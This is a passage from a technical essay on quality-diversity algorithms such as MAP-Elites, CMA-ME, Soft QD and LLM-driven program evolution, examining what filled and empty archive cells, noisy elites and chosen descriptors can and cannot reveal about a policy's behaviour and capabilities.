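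The evaluation counts conflict here too. The main text gives 640 evaluations each for MAP-Elites and random sampling, and 729 for a systematic grid search of joint angles. The Methods section gives 420 and 512. The lower figures fit the other details, since 120 initial candidates and 30 batches of 10 make 420, and eight angles for each of three joints make 512 combinations. On either count, MAP-Elites had no more than 10 evaluations per cell.

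All three methods found roughly the right edge where it was easy to reach, with much of the arm resting on the table. In the middle of the range, MAP-Elites reached higher positions than the other two. At the hard end, grid search found only a few points and random sampling did worse, while MAP-Elites found high positions throughout. Mouret and Clune consider these data too preliminary for reliable statistics.

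They posted the paper as an early draft because other researchers were already using the algorithm and had asked for a description to cite. They planned to redo every experiment before final publication and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about the algorithm's performance. Mouret's page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* still lists the paper as a preprint.

### Lineages that cross the map

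In the retina experiment, Mouret and Clune found that most elites had a parent in the same region of the map, and none in their sample had a parent more than halfway across it. Many of the best elites descended from a parent a medium distance away rather than from an immediate neighbor.

Over many generations, these steps add up. Mouret and Clune traced four randomly chosen elites back to their origins and found that their lineages had all started from the same random network and passed through distant regions of the map.

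Such detours help because a policy that a search for one cell would discard can survive in another cell and produce offspring that land back in the first. In the maze example, a search for only the southwest cell would have dropped candidate 3 and so never produced candidate 4.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called this "goal switching" in 2015. Four lineages can show that goal switching happens but not that it is necessary, since separate searches for each cell might have found equally good elites without it. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this, MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

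Goal switching relies on good policies for different cells being similar. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that elites are likely to be concentrated in one part of parameter space, even if their behaviors are spread out. In a maze, for example, most good policies have to avoid walls wherever they end up. A mutant of any elite is likely to inherit this skill, which a random network usually lacks. Vassiliades and Mouret aimed to use this similarity to get equally good archives from fewer evaluations.

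### Kinds that the grid leaves out

Mouret and Clune concede that fixing the features in advance is a drawback. No new type of cell can appear during a run, so MAP-Elites cannot show open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of things keep arising. They contrast this with nature, where beavers create environments in which other species can specialize.

Lehman and Stanley had made a similar point about local competition. Natural niches don't lie in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, and one way of life can make others possible. An animal's stomach or waste can be a niche for other organisms.

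Dividing the cells more finely during a run, as in the retina experiment, doesn't remove this limit, because it separates smaller differences in the same features without adding a new one. If a maze robot's policy learned to push obstacles aside, any policy that stopped in the same cell with a little more charge left would still replace it. Mouret and Clune leave it to future work to design an algorithm whose feature space grows during the search.

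### Archives of programs

An archive can also hold computer programs, with a language model making the mutations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. The user supplies an initial program and a function that scores results. In each round, the system draws a parent program and several others from its database and puts them into a prompt as examples. The language model proposes changes to the parent. The system then runs and scores the changed program, and adds it to the database if it is promising. One program developed this way found a method of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses.

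The white paper describes the database only briefly. The database draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, in which separate populations evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members. Novikov and colleagues don't specify which features define the cells, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes the lack of further detail. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an application to encrypted computing, mentions program length and code complexity as examples of what the system balances against the score.

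Novikov and colleagues report that optimizing several scores at once often improved the one score they cared about. They suspect that programs that excel by different criteria also differ in structure, so mixing them in a prompt leads the language model to make more varied proposals. If so, variety provides better examples for the prompt as well as more parents for the search.

OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, gives each island its own grid, with axes such as complexity and diversity. A new program joins its parent's island and enters a cell if the cell is empty or holds a program with lower fitness. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) applies OpenEvolve to a problem in combinatorics and bases part of the fitness on a language model's evaluation.

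*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for document search, uses code length as one axis and edit distance from the rest of the population as the other. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes programs by diversity, complexity and performance. Its archive holds only ten programs by default, and each prompt includes the current best and four others.

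Length and edit distance describe a program's text rather than what it does when it runs. Two programs that give identical answers can occupy different cells because one is longer, while two that solve a problem by unrelated methods may compete for one cell if their length and edit distance are similar. A program's edit distance from the population also depends on which other programs are in it. An archive built on these measures can keep a search varied, but it is a poor map of what the programs can do.

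Some evidence suggests that the archive helps the search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested its components separately and surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites. The best version replaced the grid with a centroidal Voronoi tessellation, which divides the space into regions around a set of spread-out points. Migration between islands was also crucial, but too much reduced diversity and made results worse.

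In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 121 runs, each of 100 search rounds, from four such systems, including OpenEvolve. The line of descent from the first program to the final best one was short, with a median depth of 6 on mathematical problems and 4 on programming-contest problems. Most of each run's search went into branches that contributed nothing to that best program. These runs therefore largely lack the long detours of the retina experiment, though they were far shorter, and a language model can change much more of a program in one step than a random mutation changes in a network. Only OpenEvolve has an archive in the style of MAP-Elites, so the pooled figures don't show how much the archive contributed.

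Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines of code added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. This cycling occurred in nearly every run. Sorting programs into cells by length and edit distance would not prevent it, because a program that restores an old line can still score highest in its cell.

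## What filled and empty cells show

The filled and empty cells of a finished archive don't reliably show which behaviors policies can and can't produce. A cell may be empty only because the search missed it, and an elite may be in the archive only because of one lucky run.

### Empty cells

Suppose a random policy lands in a given cell with probability p. The chance that N independent samples all miss the cell is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were 3/N or more, that chance would be at most about e⁻³, or 5%. So after N misses, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. For example, after 10,000 misses, the bound is about 0.0003.

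This bound holds for one cell picked in advance. In a map with thousands of cells, a few whose p is above the bound will stay empty by chance. The bound also requires independent samples, which MAP-Elites doesn't produce, because each mutant depends on the elites already stored.

A more serious limit is that p depends on the sampler as well as the cell. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a test problem. A solution is a list of numbers, and its two features are the sums of the first and second halves of the list. Each number can contribute between −5.12 and 5.12 to its sum. Every cell of this map can be filled, because it is easy to write down a list with the required sums.

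Random sampling still misses most of it. With 100 numbers, each feature is a sum of 50 and can range from −256 to 256. High and low numbers mostly cancel out, so about 95% of uniformly drawn lists have a first sum between −41 and 41, which is 16% of the axis. The chance that the first sum falls in the top tenth of the axis is about 3 in 10³⁰. No feasible number of random samples would hit that strip, but a list whose first 50 numbers are all 5 lies in it. The 3/N bound would be correct here but would not show whether such solutions exist.

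### Stronger searches on the same map

MAP-Elites does better than random sampling because it builds on solutions it has already found, but its usual mutations have a fixed size and no preferred direction. Fontaine and colleagues propose CMA-ME (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites), which adapts both. It runs several small searches called emitters, each of which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters. After every batch, the emitter shifts and stretches its distribution toward the candidates it ranked highest. One type of emitter ranks candidates by how far they moved in a randomly chosen direction through behavior space. Another ranks candidates that filled new cells first, followed by those that most improved an occupied cell. On the map with 100 parameters, MAP-Elites filled 15.60% of the cells, the first type of emitter 28.28%, and the second 20.86%. A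 third type, which ranked candidates by fitness alone, filled only 3.20%, so adapting the distribution increased coverage here only when the ranking favored movement through behavior space or changes to the archive.

Differentiable quality diversity applies when a program can differentiate both the fitness and the descriptor. The gradient of a function is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, combine the gradients into one step,

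θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + cₖ∇mₖ(θ),

where f is the fitness and m₁ to mₖ are the numbers in the descriptor. A positive c₁ raises the first descriptor number and a negative one lowers it, so the coefficients steer a solution across the map while the first term pushes its fitness up. Their algorithm CMA-MEGA adapts the coefficients much as CMA-ME adapts its distribution over parameters. With two descriptor numbers, it has three coefficients to adjust however many parameters the solution has. On a 1,000-parameter version of the same map, MAP-Elites filled 1.17% of the cells, CMA-ME 1.21% and CMA-MEGA all of them. The 99% that MAP-Elites left empty was entirely a failure of search.

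Robot simulators often provide no such gradients. PGA-MAP-Elites (Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites; Nilsson and Cully, 2021) estimates one from experience. It records each step of the runs and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that will follow an action in a given state. It then adjusts a policy's parameters toward actions for which the critic predicts more reward. Half of the offspring come from this step and half from ordinary mutation and crossover. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) report that it outperformed every method they compared it with on simulated walking tasks, and that the gradient step was essential only early in a run. The gradient follows the reward and ignores the descriptor, so it probably helps most with cells that only a skilled policy can reach. The 1,000-parameter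 map has few such cells. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis adapted the method to it, coverage was 17.41%, against 14.32% for the same mutations without the gradient. They caution that the adaptation loses many of the method's advantages in learning from reward.

No method performs best in every case, as the coverage figures from Fontaine and Nikolaidis show. Adam, in the last column, is a widely used rule for scaling gradient steps.

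| Task | MAP-Elites | CMA-ME | CMA-MEGA | CMA-MEGA with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of sums, 1,000 parameters | 1.17% | 1.21% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Positions reached by an arm with 1,000 joints | 8.06% | 56.95% | 74.18% | 73.82% |
| Generated faces, by hair and eye color | 23.15% | 26.18% | 8.61% | 30.73% |

On the faces, the method that had filled the whole map of sums covered less than plain MAP-Elites until its step rule was changed. Merging the archives of several different searches is therefore a better way to test whether a cell is out of reach than relying on one search.

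Even then, only an argument about the problem itself can establish that a cell is impossible to fill. The arm moves in a plane and can't reach farther than its own length, so it can only reach positions within a disc. If the map is the smallest square around that disc, the corners outside the disc make up about 21% of the map and will stay empty under any search. CMA-MEGA's 74.18% coverage would then be close to the maximum of about 79%.

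Most problems offer no such argument. Fontaine and colleagues also evolved networks that play the card game Hearthstone with one fixed deck, and mapped them by average hand size and average game length. With 50,000 candidates per run, MAP-Elites filled 21.23% of the map and CMA-ME filled 28.87%. MAP-Elites therefore left at least 7% of the map empty even though those cells could be filled. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 71% a player with this deck could reach.

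### Different language models as searchers

When a language model proposes the candidates, its tendencies affect which cells the search reaches. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) studied this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The archive has two features: the share of the memory that a program touches, and the program's length multiplied by its average survival time. The model writes a program from scratch in one call out of ten and modifies a program from the archive in the others.

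The study kept the total number of model calls per round almost equal, with 250 for a single search and 62 for each of four parallel searches. After every round, the parallel searches exchanged their best programs, which became opponents for the next round and could fill empty cells in the other archives.

The single searches ended with 63.0% of the cells filled. Four searches with the same model together filled 59.0%, so running in parallel did not increase coverage. Four searches with different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) filled 80.6%. Many of the cells that stayed empty with one model could therefore be filled, and more calls to that model might not have been the best way to fill them.

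The size of the effect is less certain. Donaghy and Rastogi tested only one game, and they don't state how many runs their averages cover. They give one coverage figure for all the single-model searches, so the best of the four models may have covered more than 63.0% alone. Mixing the models also varied the opponents, and a program's survival time depends on which programs it fights, so some programs may have landed in new cells without being a new kind of program. The quality results are contradictory. The paper's table gives the mixed searches the highest final QD-score, at 45.90 against 29.85 for four copies of one model, but a figure caption attributes the highest score to the four copies.

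### Lucky elites

A filled cell can mislead because a policy may do better in one run than it usually does. Suppose that 100 candidates land in the same cell, each with a true score of 10, and that the program measures each of them once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2. The highest of 100 such readings lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. The cell will therefore hold a policy with a recorded score of about

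10 + 2.5 × 2 = 15.

If we reran the winner many times, it would average 10. A longer search makes the exaggeration worse, since the best of 10,000 such candidates would score about 17.7. The lucky elite also keeps out better policies. A newcomer with a true score of 12 needs a measured score above 15 to replace it, which happens only about 7% of the time.

*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such an elite. The best controller MAP-Elites evolved for a simulated one-legged hopper had a recorded score of 2,648.31, which the paper calls excellent, but when the researchers watched it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell over. MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score on this task than one of the newer algorithms in the comparison, so a reader who trusted the scores would have preferred the MAP-Elites archive to that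 algorithm's.

Noise also affects the descriptor, so one unusual run can put a policy in a cell where it almost never lands again, and that cell still counts toward coverage. MAP-Elites tends to favor policies whose behavior varies from run to run, because they land in many different cells and get a chance to win each one.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, set out a way to measure the damage. They treat a policy's fitness and descriptor as distributions instead of fixed values. After a search ends, they run every elite another 512 times, take the median fitness and the median of each descriptor number, and file the elite in a new, corrected archive. They chose 512 because their estimates hardly improved with more runs than that. The "QD-Score loss" is the share of the original score that disappears:

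loss = (QD-score − corrected QD-score) / QD-score.

If every cell in an archive had a reading of 15 and a true score of 10, as in the example above, the loss would be (15 − 10)/15, or about 33%.

Flageat and Cully compared seven methods on a simulated arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged one. Plain MAP-Elites consistently had the largest loss. A control that generated only random candidates and kept the best in each cell had a significantly smaller loss on every task except the four-legged walker. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing variants of the same good policies until one gets a lucky evaluation. On the two-legged walker, the random control had a higher corrected QD-score than MAP-Elites, so MAP-Elites' apparent advantage there came from luck.

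Running every candidate several times before filing it reduces the loss, but a fixed budget then covers fewer candidates. If each is run eight times, a budget of 1,024 runs per round covers 128 candidates instead of 1,024. At the smallest budget, this approach had a lower corrected QD-score than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suspect that it rejects early policies that walk only some of the time but would have made useful parents.

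It worked better to admit candidates easily and correct for lucky results later. One new method, Archive-sampling, reruns each stored policy once per round and refiles it by its running averages, so the effect of a lucky score fades. It and a close variant had the best corrected QD-scores on the four-legged walker, the hardest task. An older method, from *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), keeps a small group of policies in each cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them, whatever its score. A policy that reliably lands in the cell gradually fills it with similar offspring, while a lucky one soon disappears. This method did best on the other three tasks.

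Re-evaluation can also assign a policy a behavior that it never showed in any run. If a maze robot turns left in half of its runs and right in the other half, its average final position may lie in the middle, where it has never stopped. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can cause the same problem. Flageat and Cully acknowledge this and leave it to future work. For such a policy, the full set of reruns is more informative than its cell in the corrected archive.

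### Cells in many dimensions

Adding numbers to the descriptor would let an archive distinguish more behaviors, but each one multiplies the number of cells in the grid. Ten numbers with ten intervals each make 10 billion cells. A search that tests a million policies can fill at most 0.01% of them, even if every cell is reachable. Storing a full archive would take 40 terabytes if each policy had 1,000 parameters at four bytes each.

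The centroidal Voronoi tessellation, which replaced the grid in the best version of CodeEvolve, keeps the number of cells fixed. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret proposed it for archives. The user chooses the number of cells, say 10,000, and a program spreads that many points, called centroids, evenly through the behavior space. Each policy goes into the cell of the nearest centroid.

The cells then have to be larger. If every descriptor number runs from 0 to 1, then 10,000 equal cells would each be about 0.01 wide in two dimensions and about 0.4 wide in ten, since 0.4 to the tenth power is roughly 1/10,000. In ten dimensions, policies that differ by more than a third of the range on every feature could therefore share a cell. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) adds that large cells slow the search, because a mutant must differ substantially from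 its parent to reach a new one.

Their alternative, Soft QD, published in December 2025, does without cells. They compare each solution to a lamp that lights up the behavior space around it, with a brightness proportional to its fitness. The light at a point b is

v(b) = the largest value of fₙ × exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²) over all solutions n,

where fₙ is the fitness of solution n, bₙ is its descriptor, and σ sets how far the light spreads. The Soft QD Score is the integral of v over the whole space. If fitness is never negative, adding a solution or improving an existing one cannot lower it. As σ shrinks toward zero, the score approaches a multiple of the ordinary QD-score on a grid fine enough to give each solution its own cell.

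The integral is hard to maximize directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, works with a simpler expression:

(sum of all fₙ) − (sum over all pairs i, j of √(fᵢfⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)).

The first part of the expression rewards quality, and the second penalizes solutions for being close together. Two solutions, each with a fitness of 100, together score 200 if they are far apart. At a distance of γ they score 200 − 37 = 163, and at the same point they score 200 − 100 = 100, the same as one solution alone. The expression becomes less accurate as solutions crowd together. Three at the same point would score 300 − 300 = 0 instead of 100.

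Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested SQUAD on maps of sums with 4, 8 and 16 descriptor numbers. The strongest cell-based methods were slightly better with 4. SQUAD had the highest average scores with 16, but its QD-score lead over the closest rival was not statistically significant because the rival's results varied so much. They also used a task with five descriptor numbers that arranges colored circles to resemble a picture. SQUAD's solutions there had a mean quality of 83.37, against 74.83 for that rival, but its coverage was slightly lower, at 5.68% against 5.85%.

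SQUAD needs differentiable fitness and descriptors, which rules out many robot tasks for now. It also requires a choice of scale. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis varied γ² from 0.001 to 50, larger values gave more variety and lower quality. A small σ makes most of the behavior space look dark, while a large σ lets a few solutions light up regions where nobody has found anything. A dark region in Soft QD is therefore no better evidence that a behavior is impossible than an empty cell is.

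### What a cell throws away

An archive would leave out most of what the search tried even if its scores were reliable and every possible cell were filled. In the Hearthstone experiment, CMA-ME tested 50,000 strategies per run and kept about 2,900 as elites, or roughly 6%. Many of the rest were probably weaker versions of the elites, but the archive doesn't record which ones were different.

Two strategies can have the same average hand size and game length even though one clears the opponent's cards off the board and the other ignores them and attacks the opponent directly. If both fall in one cell, the archive keeps only the strategy with the higher fitness, which in that experiment was the average difference in health between the players at the end of the game. The other strategy is discarded even if the difference in fitness is small. Coverage doesn't change, and the QD-score is higher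 than if the cell had kept the weaker strategy, so neither measure shows the loss.

The same thing can happen when an archive files a six-legged robot's gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. A gait that lifts three legs at a time and one that lifts them one after another in a wave may both keep each leg on the ground for half of each cycle. The archive then keeps only the faster gait, though the slower one might work better on loose ground or with a damaged leg.

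Smaller cells wouldn't separate these gaits, and more slots per cell don't necessarily help, because the slots in a deep grid tend to fill with near copies of one reliable policy. To keep both gaits, the archive would need a descriptor that also records when each leg touches the ground, or a separate test of how much policies in the same cell differ.

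## Which capabilities a descriptor can reveal

An experimenter would choose a descriptor that records the timing of a robot's steps only if they already suspected that timing matters. Whether an archive can reveal a capability nobody had in mind depends on how that capability relates to the descriptor and the fitness.

### Two functions of one trajectory

Running a policy with parameters θ in a fixed situation produces a trajectory τ, from which the program computes the descriptor desc(τ). A test for a capability is another function of the same trajectory, c(τ), which equals 1 if the robot did what the test checks for and 0 if it didn't. One run can't show that a robot does something reliably, so c(τ) is only a simple stand-in for a capability.

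The search uses the descriptor and the fitness but never computes c. What the archive shows about c therefore depends on which of four relations holds:

- The descriptor fixes the capability. Some function g gives c(τ) = g(desc(τ)) for every trajectory. If the descriptor is the final position, anyone can read from the map whether a robot stopped in the north-east corner.
- Certain cells require the capability. Every trajectory that ends in those cells has c(τ) = 1, while elsewhere both values occur.
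- The capability is statistically independent of the descriptor and the fitness. Knowing a policy's cell and score then makes it neither more nor less likely that the policy has the capability.
- Fitness selects against the capability. Among policies in the same cell, those that have it tend to score lower and lose their place.

One capability can fall under different relations in different parts of the map.

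### A robot and a crate

Suppose a robot moves around a room, and the archive sorts policies into 100 cells by the robot's final position. One policy in every hundred can push a crate, and the search fills all the cells.

If pushing is independent of position and fitness, each elite has a 1% chance of being a pusher. If the elites are also independent of one another, the chance that the archive holds at least one pusher is

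1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The map doesn't show which elites are pushers. An archive of 100 elites has a 63% chance of containing at least one, the same as a random sample of 100 policies, so the archive doesn't help find pushers. A longer search doesn't help either, because a search that tests a million policies runs about 10,000 pushers and still keeps one on average. In a real archive many elites are related, and a pusher's offspring probably often push too. Pushers would then cluster, which makes an archive with none more likely.

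Now suppose that pushing affects speed, and speed is the fitness. The table below gives the chance that the finished archive holds at least one pusher, assuming that every cell receives the same number of candidates and that each candidate has a 1% chance of being a pusher.

| Candidates per cell | Pushing doesn't affect speed | Pushers are always slower | Pushers are always faster |
|---|---|---|---|
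| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 63% | 1% | 87% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.01% | 95% |
| 10 | 63% | practically 0 | over 99.99% |

If pushers are always slower, a pusher survives only in a cell where every candidate is a pusher. With two candidates per cell, that happens in one cell out of 10,000. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to remove the capability. The real effect would be stronger than the table suggests, because once the elites no longer push, fewer of their offspring will push.

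The result changes if the crate blocks a passage and ten of the 100 cells lie behind it. A robot that can't push the crate stops in front of it, so only pushers reach those ten cells. Slow pushers stay in the archive because no faster policy competes with them there. Once the search has filled those cells, the archive holds at least ten pushers, although neither axis of the map measures pushing. Without pushers, coverage couldn't exceed 90%.

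This works only if the robot can get the crate out of the way. A policy that moves the crate halfway still stops in front of it and gets no credit for the progress. *Towards QD-suite* (2022) proposes benchmark problems, including one that tests this difficulty. In that problem, the descriptor stays constant within some regions of parameter space, and whether a search leaves such a region depends on how it mutates and selects policies.

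### Aligned and unaligned descriptors

In the crate example, the layout of the room determines whether variety in position leads to pushing. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) studied whether variety in behavior leads to the capability that fitness is supposed to measure. In their terms, a descriptor is aligned with quality to the degree that finding new behaviors tends to lead to higher fitness. In a fairly easy maze, searches with unaligned descriptors often took longer to find adequate solutions.

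The 2015 study measured each search's variety with the same descriptor that drove it. *Quality Diversity*, the larger study that followed in 2016, separated the two roles. It compared two descriptors for a robot that drives forward at constant speed and can only steer:

- The final position consists of two coordinates.
- The direction descriptor has five numbers, one for each fifth of the run, which specify whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

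Final position is highly aligned with reaching the goal, because a search that keeps finding new end points will eventually find the goal. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) notes that the score can be computed from the descriptor. Direction is largely unaligned, because a search can find all 1,024 combinations without any robot reaching the goal. In a more extreme example from *Quality Diversity under Sparse Reward and Sparse Interaction* (2023), a robot produces endless variety by rotating at its starting point.

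The 2016 study used three mazes. The small one has a single trap around the start. The other two, called gauntlets, chain several mazes of similar difficulty together and have time limits so strict that a robot can't enter a trap and still reach the goal. Fifteen search methods each ran 20 times on every maze, with 250,000 evaluations per run on the small maze and a million on the gauntlets. The methods included search by fitness alone, novelty search, novelty search with local competition and MAP-Elites. Every method except fitness search used final position, direction or both to drive the search.

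The researchers assumed that the user wants variety in direction, so they calculated every method's QD-score from the 1,024 direction cells, whichever descriptor the search had used. They measured quality for this score by the drivable distance to the goal, while the searches had access only to the misleading straight-line distance. A robot that reaches the goal scores 1,000, so a perfect archive scores 1,024,000.

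On the small maze, every method found the goal in every run. MAP-Elites with direction as its descriptor mostly scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three of its 20 runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. In those three runs, every direction cell held a robot, but the 100% coverage didn't show that many of these robots only drove around inside the trap and couldn't get out.

The unaligned descriptor did worse on the gauntlets. Methods driven only by direction were significantly worse at finding solutions than plain fitness search (p < 0.05). On the harder gauntlet, only one of these methods found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. All methods that used final position, alone or with direction, beat fitness search (p < 0.001).

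As the mazes got harder, searches driven by final position overtook direction-driven searches even on the scores for variety in direction. Direction-driven searches scored higher on the small maze, and the two scored about the same on the easier gauntlet. On the harder gauntlet, searches driven by final position scored significantly higher, although they had received no reward for facing new directions. The QD-score adds up quality, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they filled more direction cells; they may have filled fewer cells with robots that got much further. The researchers didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, so the results near the 0.05 level are less secure than the others, and they didn't intend their tests as a definitive ranking.

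Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, propose searching with several descriptors at once. With two descriptors, the MAP-Elites version keeps a grid for each, picks equal numbers of parents from both grids, and offers every offspring to both. Two grids of 1,024 cells have 2,048 cells in total, whereas a single grid combining both descriptors would have 1,048,576.

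A version based on novelty search has three objectives: novelty in position, novelty in direction, and local competition among robots with similar directions. In the 2016 experiments it was consistently among the best methods by QD-score. On the harder gauntlet it was statistically tied with local competition driven by position alone (p = 0.163), but it reached high scores sooner. The methods that combined descriptors added variety, but they were worse at solving that maze than either novelty search or local competition driven by position alone (p < 0.05).

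This remedy requires knowing which capability the second descriptor should promote. *Quality Diversity* suggests testing a candidate descriptor by running novelty search with it and checking whether this beats fitness-based search. The test needs a score for the capability, so it can't help with a capability that nobody has named. A high QD-score can't replace the test, since Feiden and Garcke (2023) found that it is poorly suited to predicting whether a given search configuration will solve a maze.

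### Three kinds of surprise

An archive can surprise people in different ways, one of which is visible in the map itself. Suppose the designer of the room believed the crate was too heavy to move and expected the ten cells behind it to stay empty. The first elite in one of those cells would be a surprise, and the designer would need only the descriptors and a prior belief about which cells are impossible to recognize it.

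Another designer expects robots to push the crate, but one climbs over it instead. It gets the same descriptor as a robot that pushed the crate and lands in the same cell, so the map looks as the designer expected. Someone has to watch the run or examine the trajectory to notice that the robot climbed. If there is any other way past the crate, a filled cell behind it doesn't show that the elite there pushed it.

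In the remaining case, an elite in some distant cell could push a crate, but it never came near one during its run. Its descriptor and trajectory would be the same if it couldn't push crates. Finding out whether it can requires running its policy in a new test.

An archive that stores only descriptors and scores can show that an agent reached a cell thought to be unreachable. It must also store trajectories, or be able to reproduce them, to show that an agent reached a cell in an unexpected way. It must store the policies to reveal a capability that the descriptor doesn't measure.

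### Measuring stored policies again

Nobody can recover from the descriptors what they left out. If a pusher and a non-pusher have the same descriptor, any calculation based on it gives the same answer for both. This applies to a trained neural network as much as to a simple formula. Information theory states the general rule as

I(c; desc(τ)) ≤ I(c; τ),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells us about another. In the crate example with independent pushing, the left side is zero.

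A descriptor can discard a very large amount of information about behavior. *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (Tarapore and Mouret, 2015) represents a six-legged robot's gait as a table of zeros and ones recording whether each leg touches the ground at each time step. Averaging this table over time gives the six-number descriptor from Clune's slides, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. If a run has 100 time steps and a leg is on the ground for 50 of them, about 10²⁹ different contact patterns for that leg have the same average.

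Most archives store the policies as well, so an experimenter can run them again and measure something else. Testing all 100 elites in the crate example takes 100 runs, compared with perhaps a million for the original search. If the simulation involves chance, each elite needs several runs. The experimenter can also place a crate in front of every elite, including those that never encountered one.

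A later test can find only agents that the archive kept. If pushing is independent of position and fitness, testing every elite has the same 63% chance as before of finding a pusher. If pushing slows agents down, testing will probably find none, even if the search evaluated thousands of pushers.

Keeping a random sample of the rejected policies would reduce this loss. If 1% of them push, a sample of 1,000 has a more than 99.99% chance of containing at least one pusher, even when pushers are slow. The sample should include policies from early rounds, before selection has made pushers rarer.

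The experiments in *Quality Diversity* avoided the problem differently. The search used final position as its descriptor, but the researchers also scored the behaviors it found by direction, so a robot could count toward the direction score even if the search later dropped it. This works only if the experimenter chooses the second descriptor before the run. Stored policies can be tested in new ways after the run, but someone still has to think of each test, such as one with a crate.

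### No neutral measure of similarity

Recording every property of a behavior and weighting them all equally does not avoid the need to decide which differences count. Satosi Watanabe showed this in the 1960s with his ugly duckling theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story. It implies that when all properties count equally, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument in three premises:

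1. Any two things that differ satisfy the same number of possible predicates in common as any other two that differ. A predicate is a description such as "is white".
2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they don't.

It follows that any two different things are as similar as any other two. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a shorter version of this argument that treats every class of things as a property. For example, robots A and B might drive almost identically while robot C pushes crates. If these are the only robots, A and B share the classes {A, B} and {A, B, C}, and A and C share {A, C} and {A, B, C}. Every pair shares two classes, and with n robots every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻².

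The same thing happens to a descriptor. Suppose it has two yes-or-no features, whether the robot stops in the north and whether it pushes the crate, which give four kinds of robot. A northern pusher differs from a southern non-pusher on both features but from a northern non-pusher on only one. If the descriptor also includes every other property that logic can build from these two, such as "stops in the north or doesn't push", it has 2⁴ = 16 properties, and any two different kinds of robot differ on exactly eight of them. A novelty search with this descriptor would treat every two different kinds as equally far apart.

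The conclusion depends on counting every logical combination as a property and giving each the same weight. One reply is that many predicates, such as those formed with "or" and "not", don't correspond to real properties. Blumson argues that many well-motivated versions of this reply fail. For example, he argues that on the philosopher David Armstrong's version, each thing has at most one property, so no two things resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. *Respects for Similarity*, a psychology paper, also defends similarity as a useful explanation, based on what researchers know about the respects in which people compare things.

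Even measures that refer to no particular task contain such weights. Tarapore and Mouret compare two gaits, B and B′, by

1 − [H(B) + H(B′) − H(B, B′)] / max(H(B), H(B′)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a record is, and H(B, B′) is the entropy of the two records taken together. The result is 0 if each record fully determines the other. Consider a robot that lifts its legs three at a time, with each leg on the ground for half of the cycle, and a second robot that does the same half a cycle later. Their records of leg contacts are exact opposites. The Hamming distance, which counts mismatches, rates them as different as two gaits can be, while the formula gives 0.

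For these two robots, the formula gives the more sensible answer. But it also gives 0 for a gait that keeps each leg on the ground 90% of the time and its exact opposite, which keeps each leg in the air 90% of the time. The experimenter's choice between the two measures determines which gaits count as alike.

The environment gives some reason to prefer one set of weights to another. In the room with the blocked passage, pushing the crate determines whether a robot can enter ten of the cells. Whether the robot "stops in the north or has an even number of connections" has no effect on what happens to it. The physics and layout of the room therefore justify giving more weight to pushing, and the theorem doesn't show that all descriptors are equally good for a given environment.

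Weighting abilities by importance doesn't make a descriptor neutral, because the right weights change with the environment. In a room without a crate, a descriptor loses little by ignoring the ability to push. If someone later moves the robots to a warehouse full of crates, that ability may matter more than anything the archive recorded.

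## Unexpected finds with hand-chosen descriptors

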